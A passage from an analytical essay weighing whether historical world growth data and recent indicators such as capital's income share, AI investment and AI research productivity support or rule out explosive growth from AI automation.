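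By Nielsen's figures, population growth fell from about 0.25% a year in 500 BC to 0.06% in AD 500, even though population was larger by then. He still considers growth hyperbolic, because the three periods he fits with separate hyperbolas cover 89% of the last 12,000 years. That percentage exaggerates the support for a single process, because each additional hyperbola adds two constants and he chose the breaks between periods after examining the data.

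He also calls the data since AD 1 exceptionally good. Published estimates differ from their average by about 30% for AD 1, and by 10% or less between AD 400 and 1850. But two of the compilations he uses rely on the same sources, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, is much more sceptical of the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also finds little support for the claim in archaeological data that economists had largely ignored. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a one-off change explains this at least as well as a long-standing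 trend.

Whether growth accelerated much before 1500 depends on a doubtful estimate of population in AD 1, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano shows in a discussion under the essay. If population grew fivefold from AD 1 to 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of 100. For comparison, Roodman's 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and Maddison's 231 million in AD 1 imply a factor of 58.

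Christiano still prefers continuous acceleration because it needs fewer constants than a series of separate jumps, and because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel replies that growth in these centuries is consistent with both a very long trend and a transition that took a few hundred years. The figures for that period are also uncertain, and crops brought from the Americas, such as maize and potatoes, may have caused a one-time rise in population.

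Roodman objects to how Garfinkel states the claim. If the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, B is exactly 1, but any B above zero also implies that output becomes infinite in finite time. Rejecting a B of 1 therefore refutes Kremer's version of the theory but not other versions, including Roodman's.

Roodman is right about the mathematics, and his point changes what one of Garfinkel's results means. Garfinkel estimated B from population data up to 1700 and got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes 1, so it counts against Kremer's version. But the result is consistent with both steady exponential growth, where B is zero, and acceleration, where B might be 0.3 or 0.4. If the underlying figures are as poor as Garfinkel believes, even the evidence against a B of 1 is weak.

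Roodman also complains that most of this debate lacks a statistical model of the errors. Any curve fits if the errors can be any size and the data can stay on one side of it for centuries. A test needs to specify how large the errors should be and whether one error should predict the next. Roodman's own model specifies both, so its run of overestimates since 1960 counts as evidence against it. He accepts that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, all of which may be in the past.

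### Hanson's growth modes

The exponential curves Hanson fitted to world product describe separate episodes of this kind. Each curve represents a mode of growth with a constant rate. The table compares his sum of four curves with the three-curve version he prefers.

| Mode | Doubling time and start, four curves | Doubling time and start, preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years, from 2 million BC | 224,000 years, from 2 million BC |
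| Farming | 860 years, from 4700 BC | 909 years, from 4856 BC |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years, from 1730 | Not included |
| Industry | 15 years, from 1903 | 6.3 years, from 2020 |

The dates show when each mode became the largest part of the economy. Hanson admits that the 58-year mode seems to be there only because the industrial revolution was too gradual for a simple sum of three curves to fit.

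If history consists of such modes, sixty years without acceleration are unremarkable. The farming economy grew at roughly the same average rate for thousands of years. Hanson suggests that a faster mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, so the growth rate could stay flat until shortly before a jump. A new mode could also have started already. Suppose one part of the economy doubles every two years while the rest grows by 3% a year. When the fast part is 0.1% of output, it adds only 0.04 percentage points to total growth. It takes about 15 years to reach 10% of output, when it adds nearly 4 points.

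The record since 1960 fits this general idea better than it fits Hanson's own curves, both of which overestimated growth after 2000. The preferred curve doesn't predict a flat growth rate, because it places the world in the middle of a slow transition to a faster mode.

Hanson also uses the earlier modes to estimate when the next one will arrive. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as one of the three before it, the version with four curves gives 1963, 2032 or 2066. His preferred version gives 1976 or 1996, both already past when he published them. In that version, the next doubling time would be one to three weeks, because each mode grew roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before. An average over so few transitions could easily mislead. A reader quoted on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, complained that "within a century or so" was hardly a prediction, since most people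 would have forgotten it by the time anyone could check.

In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky argues that explosive growth this century remains plausible whether past growth accelerated continuously or went through separate modes, although he thinks the case is somewhat weaker in the second case. The distinction matters a lot for testing the models, because continuous acceleration should have been visible after 1960, so the record counts against it. Growth modes are compatible with almost any length of time without acceleration, so the record can hardly count against them, but it also gives them little support.

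### Three dates from one capital share

Short windows cause the same problem in tests based on computing. In Nordhaus's model, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80%. To estimate how fast capital's share was rising in the United States, Nordhaus fitted one trend to the whole period, then allowed for a break in 1990, and then for a break in 2000.

He calls the break coefficients "breaks in the trends" and gives no equation, so a coefficient could be either the yearly rise after the break or the change in the yearly rise. He treats it as the yearly rise in his text, and his numbers for business outside farming support that reading. With a break in 1990, he reports −0.15 points a year for the underlying trend and 0.21 for the break. A single line through the whole period should then fall by about 0.05 points a year if 0.21 is the full rise after 1990,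 or by about 0.09 if it is only the change. He reports a fall of 0.04, which is closer to the first figure.

The table uses this reading and assumes a capital share of 40% in 2015.

| Years used for the trend | Whole economy, points a year | Reaches 80% | Non-farm business, points a year | Reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–2013 | 0.03 | About 3350 | −0.04 | Never |
| Since 1990 | 0.19 | About 2225 | 0.21 | About 2205 |
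| Since 2000 | 0.47 | About 2100 | 0.42 | About 2110 |

With the other reading, the whole-economy dates would move to about 2265 for the trend since 1990 and 2104 for the trend since 2000. These changes are small compared with the differences between periods. Depending on the period, the same statistic implies a singularity 85, 210 or more than 1,300 years away, and for business over the whole period it is moving in the opposite direction from the one a singularity requires.

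Nordhaus's forecast of 2100 uses the trend since 2000, and its 20-year margin is far too narrow to cover the uncertainty from the choice of period. The coefficient for the break in 2000 is nine times its standard error, but this measure of significance is valid only if he chose the year without looking at the data. The break is easy to see in the data. According to Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share*, workers' share of income in non-farm business declined very gradually from about 1970 to 2000 and then fell sharply. It averaged 63% from 1947 to 2000 and 57.2% from 2010 to early 2017.

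Changing the definition of capital also changes when the decline in labour's share begins. The World Economic Forum (2016) describes work by three economists who found that labour's share has declined since 1947, with a pause between 1980 and 2000. They found that the decline was twice as large as earlier research had suggested, and that the growth of intellectual property, such as software and research, accounted for all of it. On these figures, the fall after 2000 resumes an old trend. These findings support Nordhaus's theory in one way, because information capital is driving the change, but they also make the steep decline since 2000 a poor guide to the long run.

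Later data support the direction of the trend. Karabarbounis (2024), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, reports that labour's share of American income in 2022 was the lowest since the Great Depression. But this doesn't show which slope is right, because labour's share could have fallen that low under either one. The trend since 2000 implies that capital's share rose by about 4 percentage points between 2013 and 2022, and the whole-period trend implies that it rose by 0.3.

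### Limiting the researcher's freedom

The simplest safeguard is to choose the period before looking at its growth, and for a reason unrelated to growth. A test could start when the World Bank's data begin, or when firms first bought a particular technology, but ending a curve in 1973 because it stops fitting the data afterwards breaks this rule. It also helps to start and end at similar points in the business cycle. Comparing 2007 with 2019, both just before a recession, is fairer than comparing the trough of a recession with the peak of a boom.

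Even an honestly chosen period can skew the result by chance, as the one starting in 1960 did, so a study should report results for several periods, including those that weaken its case. The claim that growth in output per person has slowed since 1960 depends heavily on including the 1960s. World growth has not come near 15% a year in any of the periods, though hyperbolic models predict that it should have by now.

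Researchers should also leave some years out of the fit and use them as a test. Korotayev and Malkov's curve could be tested on the years after 1973, and it failed within a few decades. The whole-economy capital share was falling by about 0.02 points a year up to 2000, so a forecast based on that trend would have missed the entire rise that followed. Researchers also need to test the steeper trend since 2000 on years that Nordhaus didn't use. Starting from 40% in 2015, that trend predicts a capital share of almost 45% in 2025, while the trend for the whole period predicts just above 40%.

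## How much the record since 1960 can rule out

A model of accelerating growth can be true and still predict sixty years with no apparent acceleration. How much the record since 1960 can rule out therefore depends on the test's statistical power, the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size if the effect existed. If a test with low power fails to detect acceleration, that is very weak evidence against it.

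### A worked example

Suppose computing made up 2% of spending in 1960, it has improved 10% a year faster than everything else, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Spending on computing then grows by (1.25 − 1) × 10 = 2.5% a year relative to other spending. After sixty years, computing's share rises from 2% to about 8%. Its contribution to growth is its share times its 10-point lead, so the contribution rises from 0.2 to about 0.8 percentage points a year.

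The economy in this example is heading for a singularity of the kind Nordhaus tested for, yet after sixty years computing has raised its growth rate by only 0.6 percentage points. In the World Bank's yearly figures, world growth is typically about 1.5 points above or below its trend. When a straight line is fitted to sixty years of growth rates, noise of that size typically puts the estimated change over the period off by about 0.7 points (the standard error). A conventional 5% significance test would therefore detect the 0.6-point increase only about one time in six. The increase would have to be about 1.9 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

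Even these odds assume that nothing else changed. But world growth fell by 2.1 percentage points between the 1960s and the 2010s, and slower population growth took away 0.8 points, more than computing added in the example. If the example were true, growth from everything except computing's lead would have fallen by 2.7 points, and nobody understands the slowdown well enough to tell whether that fall was 2.7 points or 2.1. Starting at a later date shrinks the downward trend but leaves fewer years to average out the noise.

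### Which versions the data exclude

The result changes quickly at higher elasticities. The last column of the table subtracts computing's contribution from the actual world growth rate of 3.0% a year in the 2010s.

| Elasticity | Computing's share after 60 years | Contribution to growth, points a year | Growth left for everything else, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2% | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 1.1 | 4% | 0.4 | 2.6 |
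| 1.25 | 8% | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 1.5 | 29% | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 2.0 | 89% | 8.9 | −5.9 |

Population grew by 1.2% a year in the 2010s. With an elasticity of 1.5, output per person, excluding computing's contribution, would have shrunk by about 1.1% a year, which is not believable. Given the other assumptions, the data therefore rule out an elasticity of 1.5 or more, but not one of 1.25. The calculation leaves out the extra investment that faster growth would pay for, so the last two rows are probably underestimates.

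The other assumptions matter as much as the elasticity. If computing improved 20% a year faster than the rest of the economy, an elasticity of 1.25 would be enough to raise its share to 29% and its contribution to 5.8 points, which the data would also exclude. But the assumed starting share of 2% is generous for the world in 1960. If computing started at 0.1%, its share would reach 29% only with an elasticity of 2, and with an elasticity of 1.25 it would still be below 0.5%.

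Computing's share is a much sharper test than total growth, because recessions and oil shocks don't obscure it. With an elasticity of 1.25, the share in the example should have risen from 3.7% in 1985 to 9.4% in 2025. In Jones's chart, information technology stayed between about 3% and 4.5% of American value added over that period. Even a rise from the bottom of that range to the top would imply an elasticity of only about 1.1. The comparison isn't exact, because the value added of technology industries differs from the income computers generate in every industry that uses them. Still, it counts against an elasticity of 1.25, which sixty years of growth rates can't rule out.

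Models in which size itself drives growth predict a much larger change. A growth rate that triples from 5% rises by ten points, about fifteen times the standard error, and nothing like that happened. Roodman's model is harder to reject because it allows for a lot of randomness. Davidson calculated each observation's percentile in the range of outcomes the model predicted from earlier data. World product in 1980 was close to the middle, while the figures for 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 all fell between the 20th and 30th percentiles. None of these is surprising alone. If the errors are independent, as the model assumes, the chance that four given observations all fall below the 30th percentile is less than 1%, but choosing those four after seeing the data makes the result look more significant than it is.

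### Thresholds and lily ponds

Some models predict no visible change in growth until machines can do most or all of the work, because the tasks that still need people limit total output.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out a threshold in dollars. In their simplest model, technology stands still and the economy invests part of its output in machines that can each replace a worker. Growth exceeds 30% a year if:

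cost of a machine worker < s^(10/7) × $150,000

Here s is the share of output that the economy saves. At a saving rate of 20%, the machine worker has to cost less than about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that hardware as fast as a human brain cost about that much when they wrote, so the missing part was software that could use that hardware as well as a brain does.

If the price of computing fell by 35% a year, the same hardware would have cost about $83 million in 2003. Even with perfect software, building more of these machines would have added less than 0.1% a year to output. In this model, growth rises tenfold each time the price falls by a factor of about 27, which takes just under eight years. An economist who studied the sixty years before the threshold would have found almost no sign of the acceleration.

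Lilies spreading across a pond are another example. If they double every year and fill the pond in year 60, they cover half of it in year 59, about 1% in year 53 and less than 0.1% in year 50. Someone who judged the danger by how much open water was left would see no problem for the first 50 years.

But somebody who counted the lilies, rather than looking at how much of the water they covered, would have noticed the doubling early on. The example also assumes that the doubling continues, though most things that start small and grow fast eventually level off. At 1% coverage, a plant that will fill the pond looks the same as one that will stop at 2%.

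### Can a threshold model fail a test?

Past growth can't test a model that is compatible with any pattern of past growth. Suppose someone gives even odds to a threshold model and to a model in which growth never accelerates. The threshold model implied a 95% chance of no acceleration by 2020, and the other model implied 100%. After sixty years without acceleration, the probability of the threshold model falls from 50% to 49%. If it had implied only a 1% chance of no acceleration, its probability would have fallen to 1%. The record doesn't rule out the threshold model because both models made this outcome likely, so the lack of a contradiction is no reason to believe it.

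Its defenders can reply that the separate parts of the model do make testable claims. One part is how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version with research, growth accelerates if:

return to research + exponent on reproducible inputs > 1

Reproducible inputs are those that the economy can make more of by investing. Erdil and Besiroglu take the return to research, 0.32, from Bloom and colleagues' work on American productivity, so the exponent on reproducible inputs has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. If machines can replace workers completely, nearly every input is reproducible and the exponent is close to 1. At present only capital is reproducible, and its share is about 0.4, so growth should not accelerate. The same inequality therefore explains steady growth now and predicts acceleration later, using a return to research that economists estimated for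 another purpose.

Kremer tested another part, the claim that more people produce more ideas. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated the populations of Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Davidson recounts that by 1500 their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match by chance is unlikely. The match isn't decisive evidence, because Eurasia also seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate, and smaller islands have fewer resources of every kind.

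Economists knew about the early acceleration and its end when they built the models. Erdil and Besiroglu count one more pattern in favour of this type of growth theory, which is that long-run growth has never been much faster than the fastest population growth.

No test of these parts covers the most important step, from machines that help workers to machines that replace them everywhere. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50%. They warn against confidence in that estimate because it relies on applying economic models to conditions in which no one has tested them.

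### Who has to prove what

Davidson thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to rule out explosive growth. In Roodman's series, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. An economist in 1750 who predicted that growth would never reach 3%, because it had never come close, would have been wrong. Someone who doesn't know why growth rose before can't be sure that it won't rise again, and 120 years of steady growth at the frontier is too short to rule that out.

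If large accelerations arrive at random, once every 300 years on average, the probability of going 120 years without one is 67%. If they arrive every 40 years on average, the probability is 5%. The past century's steady growth is therefore evidence against frequent accelerations but does little to rule out rare ones.

But Davidson also sees signs that something systematic changed, so he thinks it would be a mistake to wait for the old trend to return by itself. World product grew 5.4-fold during the slowdown he dates from 1970, compared with only 1.7-fold during the slow period from 200 BCE to 1000 CE, after which acceleration resumed. In frontier economies, growth has been steady for about 120 years, and output has grown ten- to fifteen-fold in that time.

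The first reason to give explosive growth a low prior is that such events are rare. In the largest recent survey Davidson found, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the experts rated their expertise at about 6 out of 10, and nobody asked them directly about explosive growth.

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, says that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. That figure is his judgement rather than a count. He doubted AI partly because ChatGPT had got a D on his labour economics exam, a result that is long out of date. His general point, that people thinking about a technology tend to overrate it, still holds without the exam.

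Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a later bet on this disagreement. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world product reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, in any year up to 2044. Otherwise he pays $1,000. Ignoring interest, he breaks even if his chance of winning is one in six. Quadrupling in twenty years takes growth of 7.2% a year, far below the 30% threshold. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period.

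Much of this dispute depends on whether to count by years or by doublings of world product. Roodman's series covers about 12,000 years and contains two tenfold increases in the growth rate. At that rate per year, the chance of another before 2100 is about 1%. World product doubled between 15 and 16 times over the same period, and at 3% growth it will double about three more times by 2100, so the chance based on doublings is about one in three. Two events are far too few for either estimate to be reliable, and counting by doublings assumes that the size of the economy drives change, which is the point in dispute. Davidson's own estimate is about 30%, but he bases it on when AI might replace workers and what would follow.

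### GDP as a late signal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the progress of AI, argues that world GDP is a poor guide to how close such a change is. More capable machines would speed up growth after a delay, because companies would first have to design products, test them, build factories and displace established competitors. New abilities also tend to appear first in systems too expensive for ordinary jobs, and governments might keep the best systems for themselves. Kokotajlo is concerned with the point at which people can no longer prevent a disaster, which could come years before or after growth picks up.

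Kokotajlo offered the European empires as a precedent, since they conquered much of the world before world growth took off. A critic replied that the leading countries had already been changing for some time. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and by 0.39% from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his example. The exchange suggests that a change in growth shows up earlier in the leading country than in the world as a whole, though still slowly.

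GDP might also show no sign of an acceleration in AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish the abilities that help improve AI from those useful in the rest of the economy. AI might get much better at optimising code, where a computer can check the answer at once, but hardly better at messier work. AI research would then speed up while GDP stayed on its previous trend.

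### Signals that should come sooner

The table gives recent values for four quantities that should move before world GDP does.

| Signal | 2025 | 2026 | What would point to an acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated share of tasks (code at one AI company) | Under 5% before February | 80% | Similar jumps in ordinary work |
| Computing's share of US output | No more than about 4.5% | No figure yet | A lasting rise well above 4.5% |
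| Investment by four large technology companies | $410 billion | $725 billion planned | Further growth paid for by revenue |
| Extra research effort per point of AI capability | No clear benefit from AI at the start of the year | About 9%, averaged since then | More than about 15% |

The first row comes from the AI company Anthropic, where its own model, Claude, now writes 80% of the code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Writing code is only one of the company's many tasks, and Anthropic is a very unusual employer. Jones and Tonetti's rough estimates for American business end in 2023, with machines taking over less than 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to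 raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

Computing's share of income is the best of these signals for testing Nordhaus's type of model, and so far it shows no break, though it could change fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. An industry with 0.1% of output that kept tripling would pass 1% in just over two years and 10% in just over four, but very few industries have grown that fast for long.

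AI investment is growing quickly, from about 0.4% of world product in 2025 to a planned 0.7% in 2026, but it remains far below the 24% that GATE's planner would have spent in 2025. It is also the easiest signal to misread, because it reflects what investors expect. AI companies still fund most of their spending with outside money rather than revenue, so a bubble would produce the same rise in investment for a while.

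Research productivity is the most direct signal for models in which AI speeds up its own improvement. METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. The Decoder reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. At that rate, the whole speedup took nearly three person-years. AI agents contributed only a little of the speedup.

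### Whether AI research feeds itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI speeds up research enough to keep accelerating without more people or more chips. Three numbers, multiplied together, have to exceed one:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining many tests into one score. Halving the computing that algorithms need for the same result adds about 4.5 points. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1, meaning that each time efficiency doubles, research effort must also double to keep up the same pace. A 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it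 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% per point. They get this by spreading a fourfold gain in productivity over the 16 points Claude gained after February 2025. AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that it makes them four times as productive. The engineers would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.

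That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The 9% is an average, and they think the effect is growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17%. The threshold could also fall to about 7% if algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one estimate they cite has it, and research effort still triples. Lower estimates of algorithmic progress or faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

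Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Shortages of data, chips or experiments could also stop an acceleration early. Much of the uncertainty comes from figures that AI companies keep private, such as how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.
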